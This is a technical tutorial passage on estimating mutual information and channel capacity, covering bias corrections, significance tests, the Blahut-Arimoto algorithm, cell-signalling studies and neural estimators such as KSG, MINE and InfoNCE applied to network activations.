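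A more common correction is to shuffle the inputs many times and subtract the average plug-in information of the shuffled tables from the original estimate. This needs no formula, but it tends to subtract too much, because shuffling spreads the responses to each input over cells that the real system never fills, which creates more bias than the original table had. For the reader that swaps labels, it would remove about 0.6 bits of real information.

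Extrapolation estimates the bias from how the result changes with the number of trials, $N$. The experimenter recomputes the information from halves and quarters of the data, fits the curve $a + b/N + c/N^2$, and takes $a$, the value for infinitely many trials, as the corrected estimate. If the $c$ term is negligible, the full data and the halves are enough. Suppose the halves of the city data gave 0.61 bits on average, 0.03 more than the full data. Halving the data doubles the $b/N$ bias, so the full estimate of 0.58 bits would be about 0.03 too high, and the corrected value would be 0.55.

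Lorenz and colleagues found that extrapolation usually leaves the estimate slightly too high and shuffling leaves it slightly too low, so the true value lies roughly between the two. A weighted combination, with weights tuned on simulated data, was more accurate than either. In their simulations of paired neurons, both corrections worked well once there were more than four trials for every cell of the joint table. By that rule, a nine-by-nine table would need more than 324 trials.

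The remaining approach estimates each entropy with a Bayesian method, the best known being the NSB estimator, named after Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek. Bayesian methods start with a prior, a distribution over the possible probability tables. *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (2013) explains why the standard choice, a Dirichlet prior with a fixed parameter, works badly here. Under this prior, almost all of the likely tables have nearly the same entropy, so with little data the parameter largely determines the estimate, and the error bars are narrower than the data justify. NSB mixes many such priors so that every entropy, from zero to the maximum, is about equally likely before any data come in.

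The evidence on NSB is mixed. *Entropy and information in neural spike trains* reports that it removed almost all of the bias in a model problem, and that on real recordings its estimates from very small samples agreed with those extrapolation gave from much more data. But in *To BEE or not to BEE* (2025), a comparison of many estimators, NSB did not settle on a stable value within the range of sample sizes studied. The Chao-Shen and Chao-Wang-Jost estimators, which allow for outcomes that have not appeared yet, were the most stable. *SENECA* (2026) also found NSB unreliable with small samples, and NSB returns no result when every observation is different.

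These findings probably differ because the distributions were different. Infinitely many priors are flat over entropy, and a flat prior doesn't guarantee a good estimate for a particular system. Ortega, Niebur and colleagues (2023), in *An information theoretic method to resolve millisecond-scale spike timing precision*, used NSB to measure how much information the spikes in a hawk moth's flight muscles carry about its turning, which they sorted into nine categories. The estimate kept rising as they divided each wing stroke into more time bins, so they also subtracted the average estimate from shuffled data.

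An experimenter can check any correction on data that contain no information. Bale, Ince and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient population coding of naturalistic whisker motion in the ventro-posterior medial thalamus*, recorded up to nine neurons at once in rats, which gives up to 512 possible patterns of firing and silence, mostly with 200 or fewer repeats of each stimulus. They combined extrapolation with a method that shuffles each neuron's responses separately, a kind of combination that Panzeri, Senatore and colleagues (2007) had recommended in *Correcting for the sampling bias problem in spike train information measures*. When Bale and colleagues scrambled the responses across time, so that the true information was zero, the corrected estimate for nine neurons was typically less than 1% of the value for the real data.

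The number of categories matters as much as the correction. Finer categories lose less information but leave fewer trials per cell. Panzeri and Treves suggest using about as many response categories as there are trials per input, and at least as many trials per input as there are inputs. If every recorded state is unique, each state identifies its input perfectly in the sample, and the plug-in estimate equals the full entropy of the inputs even when states and inputs are unrelated. High-dimensional states such as a language model's raw activations have this problem and need other estimators.

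### Simulated place cells

Real recordings can't show which correction is most accurate, because the true information in them is unknown. In *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity*, Sheintuch, Rubin and Ziv (2022) therefore simulated place cells, neurons of the hippocampus that fire mostly when an animal is in a particular place. They used the paths of nine real mice running along a track in 20-minute sessions. For each mouse, they simulated 100 cells, chose each cell's firing rate at every position, and generated random spikes at those rates. The chosen rates determine the true information.

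They measured information per spike, which is the average $\log_2$ ratio of a cell's firing rate at each position to its overall rate, weighted toward positions where the cell fires more. The measure is closely related to mutual information and has the same upward bias. Twenty minutes of data contains little activity, because the real place cells they were imitating were active in less than 1% of the time bins.

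Sheintuch and colleagues compared the plug-in estimate, shuffling and extrapolation with two corrections of their own. The scaled shuffle allows for the excess bias that shuffling creates. It assumes that for any one cell, the bias of the real estimate is a fixed fraction of the shuffled information, whatever the length of the recording. Comparing a short stretch $t_1$ with the full recording $t_2$ then gives the fraction:

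$$I_{\text{corrected}} = I(t_2) - I_{\text{shuffled}}(t_2)\,\frac{I(t_1)-I(t_2)}{I_{\text{shuffled}}(t_1)-I_{\text{shuffled}}(t_2)}$$

Their other correction extrapolates with a different curve, $a + b/(1+ct)$, where $t$ is the length of the recording. The usual curve fits short recordings poorly because it goes to infinity as $t$ approaches zero, while the real estimate stays finite.

| Method | Average error (bits per spike) | Standard deviation across cells |
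|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, no correction | +0.26 | 0.28 |
| Shuffled mean subtracted | −0.21 | 0.29 |
| Extrapolation, usual curve | +0.18 | 0.28 |
| Scaled shuffle | −0.04 | 0.27 |
| Extrapolation, bounded curve | −0.05 | 0.27 |

Subtracting the shuffled mean, probably the easiest correction, replaced an overestimate with an underestimate almost as large. The new methods removed most of the average error, but the estimate for a single cell was still typically off by more than a quarter of a bit, about as much as two simulated recordings of the same cell differed. The corrections are therefore much more useful for averages over many cells than for a single cell.

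Sheintuch and colleagues designed two of the five methods they compared, and they left out Panzeri and Treves's correction and NSB. But the older methods erred in the same directions in simulations by Lorenz and colleagues, and the ranking was the same when Sheintuch's group tested the methods on real neurons. The group joined six sessions into two hours of data, where little bias remains, and tried to estimate the two-hour value from 20 minutes of data. The new methods were 0.05 and 0.04 bits per spike too low, shuffling was 0.17 too low, and ordinary extrapolation was 0.09 too high.

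The bias could also hide a real effect. The mice ran the track more often as they got used to it, so early sessions had fewer passes and more bias. In short stretches of data, only the corrected estimates showed an increase in information as the mice learned the track.

### Testing whether the information is above zero

A corrected estimate gives the amount of information, but a separate test is needed to determine whether there is any, because the estimate can be positive by chance. When inputs and states are unrelated, a three-by-three table with plenty of trials gives a corrected estimate above zero about 40% of the time.

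When trials are independent and the table is well filled, $2N\ln 2$ times the plug-in estimate approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $(S-1)(R-1)$ degrees of freedom if input and response are unrelated. The city table gives 72.2, far above the 5% threshold of 9.49 (0.076 bits).

The mean of that distribution is also $(S-1)(R-1)$, which is the first-order bias in other units. Subtracting the bias from the estimate therefore means subtracting it from the threshold too, and the decision stays the same. Bâ's derivation shows that the corrected estimator gives no protection against false positives if the threshold is right, although the same paper recommends it for that purpose.

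The chi-square approximation is poor when the table is sparse. A null distribution from shuffled data is better, provided that every order of the inputs was equally likely. The mean of the mutual information values from the shuffled data estimates the bias, and their upper tail gives the threshold for the test.

With enough trials, even a hundredth of a bit is highly significant, so a very small p-value doesn't mean a lot of information. Some researchers express the estimate as a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the shuffled mean. Sheintuch and colleagues found that this score rises with the length of the recording and the cell's activity, even if the cell's tuning is no sharper. The z-score is therefore a poor way to compare cells or layers recorded with different amounts of data.

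### Reporting the result

A result in bits means little without the maximum, which is the entropy of the inputs or of the responses, whichever is smaller. In the city example, 0.55 bits is 35% of the 1.58-bit maximum. The same figure would be 55% of the maximum for a lamp that is on half the time, and 17% for nine equally frequent labels. The number of trials, the number of categories and the correction also belong in the report, because the size of the bias depends on them.

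The estimate also needs a confidence interval. The plug-in information averages the logarithm in step 3 over trials, so its standard error is roughly the standard deviation of that logarithm divided by $\sqrt N$. For the cities this is 1.08/√90 = 0.11 bits, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 0.8 bits around the corrected estimate. This approximation fails if the true information is near zero, because the estimates then follow the lopsided chi-square distribution.

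Another way to get the standard error is the bootstrap, which draws new sets of $N$ trials, with replacement, from the recorded ones. Resampling adds noise to a table that is already noisy, so the plug-in information from each new set is inflated twice. It is safer to use the bootstrap only for the spread and centre the interval on the corrected estimate. *Invariant neural responses for sensory categories revealed by the time-varying information* does this, using the bootstrap for the standard error and a separate procedure to correct the estimate.

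None of these intervals accounts for the bias that remains after correction. Paninski showed that when there are few trials for the number of categories, standard intervals drastically understate the error, and estimates can stay biased even after the usual corrections. An easy check is to recompute the result with half the trials. If the corrected estimate moves by much more than its standard error, the interval is too narrow.

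Finally, the experimenter should report how many conditions they searched. Suppose they compute the information between city and answer for probes on 40 layers and report only the highest estimate. If the layers were independent, the 5% threshold for the largest of the 40 estimates would be about 0.14 bits, nearly twice the threshold for a single layer. Layers are not independent, but shuffling accounts for this dependence if the experimenter applies each shuffle to all 40 layers and records the largest value.

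Constantinou, Gonzalo Cogno and colleagues (2016), in *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms*, followed this principle when they looked for information about brain rhythms at many time lags before and after a neuron fired. They corrected each estimate by subtracting the mean of 100 shuffles, but called a neuron informative only if its estimate exceeded the largest shuffled value at any lag. Such a threshold controls false positives, but it does not remove the part of the highest estimate that is due to chance. To get an unbiased estimate of the information in the best layer, the experimenter has to measure it again on new trials.

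## Finding the channel capacity

A value in bits describes a system together with the inputs that the experimenter happened to present. The neuron that matches a lamp in 80% of trials carries 0.278 bits when the lamp is on half the time. If the lamp is on in 90% of trials, the value falls to 0.105 bits, although the neuron responds to light and dark exactly as before. The channel capacity removes this dependence by using the most favourable input frequencies:

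$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

The experiment supplies $p(y|x)$, the distribution of states $y$ that follows each input $x$, which information theorists call the channel. The capacity depends only on the channel, so two experimenters who present the same inputs at different frequencies should find different amounts of mutual information but the same capacity. (It is distinct from information processing capacity, which counts the functions of past input that can be read linearly from a state.)

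Capacity is also useful when nobody knows how often each input occurs in nature. Hansen and O'Shea (2015), in *Limits on information transduction through amplitude and frequency regulation*, use it on yeast for this reason, since we cannot know how often a yeast cell encounters stress of a given strength.

How often each input is used can change the conclusion. Witteveen, Rosen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing information transmission in optogenetic Wnt signaling*, used light to switch on a signalling pathway in human kidney cells for up to 20 hours, then measured how strongly each cell expressed a fluorescent reporter gene. When they treated all durations as equally likely, the reporter carried 0.67 bits of information about the duration, too little for a reliable on/off decision. With only darkness and one long signal, it carried almost 1 bit. A mix of darkness, a short pulse and a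 long signal gave the maximum, 1.12 bits, which is the channel capacity.

All this assumes that the channel stays the same when the frequencies change. The assumption fails if a cell adapts to frequent stimulation or if the experimenter retrains the probe on the new mix of inputs.

### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

For a fixed channel, mutual information is a concave function of the input frequencies, as Tavakoli, Nguyen and Bose (2026), in *Parameter Estimation of Mutual Information Maximized Channels*, note. A search therefore cannot get stuck on a local peak. The standard search is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Cui and Marzen (2026), in *An Investigation of the Channel Capacity of Bacterial Chemotactic Sensors*, apply to the receptors of *E. coli*:

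1. Give every input a weight $p(x)$ above zero, with the weights adding up to one.
2. Find how often each state would occur overall: $p(y) = \sum_x p(x)\,p(y|x)$.
3. Score each input by how much its states differ from that overall distribution: $D(x) = \sum_y p(y|x)\log_2 \frac{p(y|x)}{p(y)}$.
4. Multiply each weight by $2^{D(x)}$ and rescale the weights so that they add up to one again.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the weights barely change.

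Cui and Marzen use natural logarithms and $e^{D(x)}$, which gives the same update because the logarithm and the power have the same base.

The weighted average of the scores is the mutual information at the current weights, which cannot exceed the capacity. The largest score cannot be below the capacity, so the search can stop once the two values are nearly equal.

Suppose a lamp can be red, orange or off, and a neuron always fires for either colour and never fires when the lamp is off. Red and orange then produce the same state.

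| | Red | Orange | Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Score (bits) | 0.585 | 0.585 | 1.585 |
| Weight × 2^score | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| New weight | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| New score (bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At equal frequencies the neuron fires in two thirds of trials and carries 0.918 bits, the average of the first three scores. One update lowers the share of trials in which it fires to one half and raises the information to 1 bit. All the scores are now equal, so this is the capacity. The neuron does not distinguish red from orange, so only their combined frequency matters. Frequencies of 1/2, 0 and 1/2 would also reach capacity, and in general a channel may have many optimal sets of frequencies.

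Noisy channels usually need more updates. For the probe that confused Paris with Rome, the algorithm converges to 45% of prompts for Cairo and 27.5% each for Paris and Rome. The information rises only from 0.58 to 0.61 bits, so equal frequencies were already close to the best choice.

A language model that computes without internal randomness gives the same activations whenever it receives the same prompt. If 50 cities each appear in one fixed prompt and all 50 states differ, the capacity is log₂ 50 = 5.64 bits, whatever the model has learned. The states for different cities can overlap only when the experimenter adds noise by varying the rest of the prompt. The capacity for cities therefore depends on how the experimenter varies the rest of the prompt, which the report of the result should describe.

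### What a cell's interior carries about a chemical outside

Cell biologists have used channel capacity to estimate how much a single cell can register about the concentration of a chemical around it. In *Information Transduction Capacity of Noisy Biochemical Signaling Networks*, Cheong, Rhee and colleagues (2011) studied tumour necrosis factor (TNF), a protein that triggers inflammation. When TNF binds to receptors on a cell's surface, a protein called NF-κB moves into the nucleus and switches on genes. The researchers exposed mouse cells to different concentrations of TNF and, after 30 minutes, measured the NF-κB in the nuclei of thousands of individual cells.

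The channel from TNF to NF-κB had a capacity of 0.92 bits. The best inputs clustered at low and high TNF concentrations, and a cell's NF-κB level indicated little more than whether TNF was present. Several other signalling pathways also had capacities of about 1 bit. The highest value was 1.61 bits, for a receptor that helps lay out the body of a fly embryo.

A cell could do better by combining pathways. TNF also activates a second protein, ATF-2, which on its own carried 0.85 bits. For $n$ independent pathways with normally distributed signal and noise, each with a ratio $s$ of signal variance to noise variance, the joint information is

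$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + ns)$$

Two such pathways of 1 bit each ($s = 3$) would together carry 1.4 bits rather than 2, because they carry much of the same information. By this reasoning, NF-κB and ATF-2 should have carried 1.27 bits together, but Cheong and colleagues measured 1.05. A model in which both pathways branch from one noisy shared stage predicted 1.03. The shared stage is probably the activation of the receptor, and in the model its capacity is 1.26 bits. By the data processing inequality, the pathways after that stage could not together carry more than this, however many there were.

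Reducing noise does not necessarily increase the information a response carries about its input. Cheong and colleagues compared normal cells with cells that lacked a feedback mechanism that dampens the TNF receptor. The feedback raised the information at 30 minutes but lowered it at four hours, when it reduced the range of the response by more than it reduced the noise.

A measurement at one moment may also miss information in how the response changes over time. Cheong and colleagues gave cells a gene for a fluorescent protein that accumulated for as long as NF-κB was active. After about ten hours of exposure, they estimated that the accumulated activity could carry at most 1.64 ± 0.36 bits. Averaging over time added little because each cell's response was already steady and most of the variation was between cells. Averaging over 14 cells gave up to 1.8 bits.

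*Application of information theory in systems biology* (Uda, 2020) reviews later work in which researchers filmed living cells and treated the whole time course as the response. This can't lower the true capacity, since the time course includes every single time point. *High capacity in G protein-coupled receptor signaling* (Keshelava, Solis and colleagues, 2018) puts the resulting estimates at around 1.5 bits and offers the explanation that several measurements of one cell partly reveal what kind of cell it is, which makes its response to the chemical easier to interpret.

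Other experiments also vary the input over time. Nałęcz-Jawecki, Gagliardi and colleagues (2023), in *The MAPK/ERK channel capacity exceeds 6 bit/hour*, sent random trains of light pulses to cells with a light-sensitive receptor and found a capacity of at least 6 bits per hour. This is consistent with the figures near 1 bit, which are for a single dose, because a pathway that transmits little information about each input can transmit a lot in an hour if it can respond to many inputs.

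### Why pooling different cells lowers the estimate

In the TNF experiment, each cell received one concentration, so the response distribution for that concentration combined many different cells. Suppose half the cells in a dish produce 10 units of a protein at a low dose and 20 at a high dose, while the other half are more sensitive and produce 20 and 40. Each cell's response perfectly distinguishes the two doses, so it carries 1 bit if the doses are equally frequent. But an observer who finds 20 units in an unknown cell cannot tell which dose it received. Half of all responses are 20 units, so the pooled data contain only 0.5 bits about the dose, and no other dose frequencies would give more.

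Goetz, Akl and Dixit (2024), in *The ability to sense the environment is heterogeneously distributed in cell populations*, give a general proof. Let $\Theta$ stand for the lasting properties of a cell, such as its number of receptors. If the dose $X$ is independent of these properties, then

$$I(X;Y|\Theta) = I(X;Y) + I(X;\Theta|Y)$$

The last term, which is 0.5 bits in the example, is the extra information about the dose that an observer would gain from knowing the cell's properties as well as its response. It cannot be negative, so the average information within cells is at least as large as the pooled information. An individual cell can still carry less information than the pooled figure, because the proof covers only the average.

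To measure information within individual cells, Keshelava and colleagues stimulated the same cells repeatedly. They used human kidney cells whose surface has a G protein-coupled receptor (GPCR) that triggers calcium release inside the cell in response to acetylcholine. Each of the 433 cells received seven acetylcholine concentrations, five times each, in ten-second pulses with a rinse in between. Five responses are too few to estimate a cell's response distribution at each dose, so the researchers estimated each cell's average response separately but assumed that the noise at a given dose had the same distribution in all cells.

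The capacity averaged 2.06 bits per cell with interpolation between the doses, and 1.65 bits with only the seven tested doses. Some cells responded mainly to differences between low concentrations and others to differences between higher ones. Pooling the cells would make this variation look like noise.

Two features of the method could have made these figures too high. First, the researchers gave the doses in rising order, because the cells' responses weaken with repeated stimulation and traces of a strong dose might linger. Repeats of a dose were therefore close together in time, so slow drift would make them differ less than repeats spread over the whole session. Second, the researchers measured noise as each response's distance from the average of a set of five that included it, which makes the standard deviation about a tenth too small. When noise is low, this could add about 0.16 bits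 to the estimate. Neither problem seems large enough to bring the capacity down to 1 bit. Correcting for the weakening of the responses raised the estimate by 6%.

Goetz and colleagues compared pooled and single-cell estimates for one pathway, in which a growth factor drives a protein called FoxO out of the nucleus. The pooled capacity was about 1 bit, but most individual cells had a higher capacity, many close to 2 bits, the maximum possible with the four doses used. They estimated each cell's noise from measurements taken between 60 and 90 minutes after a change of dose. These measurements are not independent trials, so the single-cell values may be somewhat high.

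Hansen and O'Shea estimated the effect of cell differences without repeating the stimulus. They put two copies of a gene's control region into each yeast cell, one attached to a yellow fluorescent protein and the other to a blue one. Differences between cells, such as their stage of growth, affect both colours together, while random variation in each copy's expression affects each colour separately. Removing the shared variation raised the estimated capacity of two natural genes from 1.2–1.3 bits to about 1.5–1.6 bits.

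The pooled figure applies to an observer who examines one cell without knowing its properties, while the higher, corrected figure applies to an observer who knows those properties or has adjusted to them. The machinery inside a cell probably compensates for some but not all of the cell's peculiarities, so Hansen and O'Shea treat the two figures as lower and upper bounds on the information the cell can use.

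The same problem would arise if an experimenter pooled activations from several networks trained from different random starting weights. The tenth unit of one network may not respond to the same thing as the tenth unit of another, so each network might carry full information about the input while the pooled data showed almost none.

### Limits of the measure

Hansen and O'Shea warn that a capacity of 1 bit does not guarantee that two inputs can be told apart without error. Researchers often translate a capacity of $C$ bits into $2^C$ distinguishable inputs (two for 1 bit, four for 2 bits), but this is Shannon's result for a channel that a sender can use many times, with a code that spreads each message over a long series of inputs. A cell that must respond to a single dose cannot use such a code.

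Suppose a reader chooses among nine labels, is right 60% of the time, and spreads its errors evenly over the other eight. Its capacity is almost exactly 1 bit. Yet if we present only two of the nine inputs, equally often, even the best guess from its answers will be wrong in 22.5% of trials. A capacity of 1 bit can therefore come from weak evidence about many inputs, without any two being perfectly distinguishable. However, a capacity below 1 bit, such as the 0.92 bits for NF-κB, does rule out perfect discrimination between any two of the tested inputs.

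Jetka, Nienałtowski and colleagues (2018) point out in *An information-theoretic framework for deciphering pleiotropic and noisy biochemical signaling* that the capacity also does not show which inputs a state separates. It therefore helps to report how often an observer could tell each pair of inputs apart. *Information-theoretic analysis of multivariate single-cell signaling responses* does this for NF-κB and finds that following the response over time strongly improves discrimination only between high concentrations of TNF.

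The input frequencies that maximize the mutual information may never occur in practice, though some systems come close to them. Uda describes measurements in fly embryos, where the level of one protein carries almost 1.5 bits about another protein at its natural concentrations, compared with a capacity of about 1.7 bits. Bacteria may carry far less than their capacity. Cui and Marzen calculated that the receptors of ordinary *E. coli* could carry at most 0.9 to 1.5 bits per second about an attractive chemical, if the cell gets a new reading every 0.22 seconds. Other researchers measured rates of about 0.01 bits per second in shallow gradients. Reaching the calculated maximum requires the bacterium to alternate between almost none of the chemical and a saturating dose, which is very different from swimming through a shallow gradient. To find how much information a system carries in ordinary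 use, an experimenter has to measure the natural inputs and calculate the mutual information for those.

The range of tested inputs also limits the measured capacity. With seven doses, the capacity cannot exceed log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits, even if the cell responds without noise. Adding inputs can raise the capacity but never lower it, because the algorithm can give the new ones zero weight. Apart from estimation error, the measured capacity is therefore a lower bound on the capacity for the full range of possible inputs. *Quantifying cancer- and drug-induced changes in Shannon information capacity of RTK signaling* describes an experiment with no intervals shorter than five minutes between pulses, which probably made the capacity of one fast pathway look too low.

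Estimation errors, by contrast, tend to make the capacity look too high. Choosing the weights that maximise the plug-in estimate adds to its upward bias, because the algorithm gives more weight to inputs that look distinct by chance. Suppose a neuron fires with probability one half, regardless of the lamp, and the experimenter runs one trial each with red, orange and off. In three quarters of such experiments, two trials give the same response and the third differs. The plug-in estimate is then 0.918 bits at equal frequencies, and the algorithm raises it to 1 bit. Averaged over all experiments, the estimate is 0.69 bits at equal frequencies and 0.75 bits after maximisation, although the true capacity is zero.

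This bias is negligible with thousands of cells and a few response categories. With small samples, the experimenter can choose the weights using half of the trials and estimate the information at those weights from the other half, with the usual correction for sampling bias. This removes the bias from choosing weights that favor chance differences between inputs. The estimate may still fall below the capacity, because the chosen weights may not be optimal. To test whether the capacity is above zero by shuffling, the experimenter has to rerun the whole algorithm on each shuffled data set.

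## Estimating information in high-dimensional activations

Counting works when the state falls into a few categories, but one layer of a language model has hundreds or thousands of continuous activations. Sorting each of 512 activations into "high" or "low" would still give 2⁵¹² possible states. Almost every recorded state would be unique, so the plug-in estimate would be meaningless.

*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) gives a rule of thumb for how many samples are needed to estimate mutual information between continuous variables. If source and state together have $D$ dimensions, each with a range of $A$, and the finest detail in their joint distribution has size $a$, the number of samples must be far above $(A/a)^D$. With $A/a = 10$, three dimensions need far more than a thousand samples, and 20 need far more than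 10²⁰. Traditional estimators often fail beyond about ten dimensions.

### Why the true value is often trivial

Part of the problem would remain even with unlimited data. A network without internal randomness computes its state $T$ from the input $X$. If different inputs always produce different states, the state identifies the input, so $H(X|T) = 0$ and $I(X;T) = H(X)$. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) explains that this holds for almost any weights, trained or random, if the units use a strictly increasing function such as tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. In these networks, the mutual information is infinite if the input is continuous, because the network can store details of the input in ever finer variations of its activations. Units that set all negative values to zero (ReLUs) can merge different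 inputs, so a network that uses them may lose some information.

The same problem arises when the source is only part of the input, such as the city a prompt names. If the prompts name 50 cities equally often and no two prompts produce the same state, every layer carries the full 5.64 bits about the city, even when the rest of the prompt varies. The exact value therefore does not show at which layer the city becomes easy to read. To get a more useful number, the experimenter has to limit either the precision of the state, with bins or added noise, or what the decoder can compute, and the result depends on the limit chosen.

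### The information bottleneck dispute

This dependence was central to a dispute about how networks learn. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that training has two phases. The network first reduces its errors, and then its hidden layers slowly lose information about the input. They proposed that this compression explains why networks perform well on new data. Their network had at most 12 tanh units per layer and received 4,096 different inputs, and they sorted each activation into 30 equal bins.

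In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) reproduced the compression with tanh units but found none with ReLUs. They explained the difference with a single unit that computes tanh($wX$) from a normally distributed input. At a weight $w$ of 1, its activations spread over all 30 bins, and the bin carries about 4.9 bits of information about the input. At a weight of 100, almost all activations fall into the two outermost bins, and the bin carries only 1.15 bits. Weights tend to grow during training, so the binned information falls, even though the unit itself loses no information because tanh is invertible.

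Goldfeld and colleagues added a small random number to each hidden unit's output, so that noise was part of the network itself. In some of these networks, the information fell during training because inputs of the same class produced increasingly similar states, which the noise made hard to distinguish. They concluded that the binned estimates in noise-free networks had measured this clustering. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022), in *Information Bottleneck*, trained networks that rounded every activation to one of 256 levels, so they could compute the information exactly. They found compression in the output layer in every experiment and in the last hidden layer of tanh networks, but not in hidden ReLU layers. Compression can therefore be real in a network with limited precision, but it is not a general feature of learning. In a network without such a limit, the estimate depends partly on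 the chosen bin width or noise level, so a finding should hold over a range of values.

### Clusters and learned codebooks

Grouping similar states is one way to make counting possible. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) collected 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent words and word pieces. At each layer, they sorted the 512-dimensional states into 10,000 clusters and estimated the mutual information between word and cluster. In a model trained to predict the next word, information about the current word fell from layer to layer. In a model trained to fill in missing words, it fell and then recovered in the top two layers. This recovery is possible because a position can regain information from other positions.

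With 1,000 words and 10,000 clusters, the table has 10 million cells for 5 million observations. The first-order formula gives a bias of 1.4 bits if every word can appear in every cluster. The actual bias was probably much smaller, since most words should appear in only a few clusters, but it could differ between layers.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues use a second network to learn the categories (*Internal Planning in Language Models*, 2025). An encoder compresses the activations from a chosen set of layers and tokens into one vector, and the method replaces this vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. A decoder is trained to reconstruct the activations from that entry. After training, each set of activations has a code number, and the researchers count how often pairs of codes occur together. They interpret only differences within one setting, because a code can carry at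 most the logarithm of the codebook's size and always discards some detail.

The true information in clusters or codes learned from separate data is only a lower bound on the information in the activations, as with any categories chosen in advance. The bound can be very loose because clustering and reconstruction preserve the largest differences between states, whatever causes them. If the topic of a prompt changes the activations more than the city does, the clusters may reflect only the topic, and the estimate for the city may be near zero even though a probe could easily read the city from the activations.

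### Nearest neighbours

The most common nearest-neighbour method is KSG, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. It avoids fixed categories by checking whether trials with similar sources also have similar states. For each trial, it finds the distance to the $k$-th nearest other trial, where two trials are close only if both their sources and their states are close. It then counts the trials within that distance on the source alone, $n_x$, and on the state alone, $n_y$. With $N$ trials, the estimate is roughly the average of

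$$\log_2 \frac{kN}{n_x n_y}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 trials and $k$ is 3. If 30 trials are close in source and 100 in state, chance alone would make 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 3 trials close in both. That is the number found, so this trial contributes 0 bits. If only 10 trials are close in state, chance predicts 0.3 trials instead of 3, and the contribution is log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits. (The full formula also corrects the logarithms for small counts.)

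KSG adapts its resolution to the data, but it depends on distances between trials. These become less informative as dimensions are added, because with many unrelated dimensions all trials are about equally far apart. Abdelaleem and colleagues tested KSG on ten pairs of hidden variables that shared 4 bits in total. Fixed random networks first turned each side of the pairs into 500 numbers. KSG's estimates were between 1 and 2.8 bits, even with 16,384 samples.

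### Variational bounds

Variational methods train a model and convert its performance into a lower bound on the information. The Barber-Agakov bound uses a model $q(x|y)$ that predicts the source $x$ from the state $y$:

$$I(X;Y) \ge \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}\left[\log \frac{q(x|y)}{p(x)}\right]$$

The closer $q$ is to the true distribution $p(x|y)$, the tighter the bound. For 50 equally frequent cities, a model $q$ that always gives the right city a probability of one half yields a bound of log₂ 50 − 1 = 4.64 bits. A probe that outputs probabilities can serve as $q$. The experimenter must evaluate it on new trials, since it could score well on its training trials by memorising them.

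For a complicated source, such as an image, it may be hard to model the whole distribution. *On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations* (2020) instead writes $q(x|y)$ as $p(x)\,e^{T(x,y)}/Z(y)$. Here the critic $T$ is a trained function that scores how well a source and a state fit together, and $Z(y)$ is the average of $e^{T(x,y)}$ over randomly drawn sources. The bound becomes

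$$I(X;Y) \ge \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}\big[T(x,y) - \ln Z(y)\big]$$

in nats. The difficulty is now to estimate $Z(y)$. MINE (mutual information neural estimation) replaces the second term with a single average over mismatched pairs, in which source and state come from different trials:

$$I(X;Y) \ge \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}[T(x,y)] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(y)}\big[e^{T(x,y)}\big]$$

A few rare pairs with very high scores can dominate the average of $e^T$. If a sample misses them, the second term is too small and the estimate too high. MINE's estimates therefore vary a lot and can exceed the true information. A variant called SMILE limits the scores in this term to a fixed range, which reduces the variance but can also cause overestimates.

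InfoNCE, another widely used method, estimates $Z(y)$ separately for each state from $K$ sources, namely the true one, $x_1$, and $K-1$ from other trials:

$$I_{\text{NCE}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{e^{T(x_1,y)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{T(x_k,y)}}\right]$$

*Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) derives this estimate from the Barber-Agakov bound, which shows that the estimate's expected value cannot exceed the true information. The estimate also cannot exceed $\ln K$, whatever the data. The sum contains the numerator $e^{T(x_1,y)}$, and all its other terms are positive, so the numerator is never larger than the sum and the fraction is at most $K$.

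*Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) connects this ceiling with a guessing task. Up to a constant, InfoNCE measures how well the critic picks the true partner out of $K$ candidates. Even a perfect critic can remove no more than the initial uncertainty, $\log K$. With 128 candidates, the estimate cannot exceed 7 bits, and measuring 20 bits would take more than a million candidates at once.

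### How much information a sample can certify

Other methods avoid this ceiling, but any method meant to give a valid lower bound without assumptions about the data has a limit. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) considers methods whose result is below the true information with at least 99% probability for every possible distribution. Given $N \ge 50$ independent samples, such a method returns at most $2\ln N + 5$ nats with at least 96% probability. That is about 34 bits for 10,000 samples and 47 bits for a million.

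The proof resembles the birthday problem. If the experimenter draws $N$ values from a set much larger than $N^2$, probably none will repeat. A vastly larger set would give the same kind of sample, so a method that is valid for both sets cannot certify more information than the smaller one allows. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the original argument that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples. The corrected number grows exponentially with the range of the critic's scores.

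The limit matters most when nobody controls either variable, such as when a researcher measures the information between two layers. The proof doesn't apply to a randomised experiment, because the experimenter already knows the distribution of the source. Suppose each prompt contains the results of 100 coin tosses, and a probe recovers all of them in each of 1,000 new trials. The state then carries far more than the 27 bits that the formula gives for 1,000 samples.

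### Which estimators work

In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (July 2026) compared the main families of estimators on data with known mutual information. They made some of the data by drawing simple pairs of variables and transforming each variable invertibly, which leaves the mutual information unchanged. They made other data by pairing images of the same class, so that the two images shared only the class.

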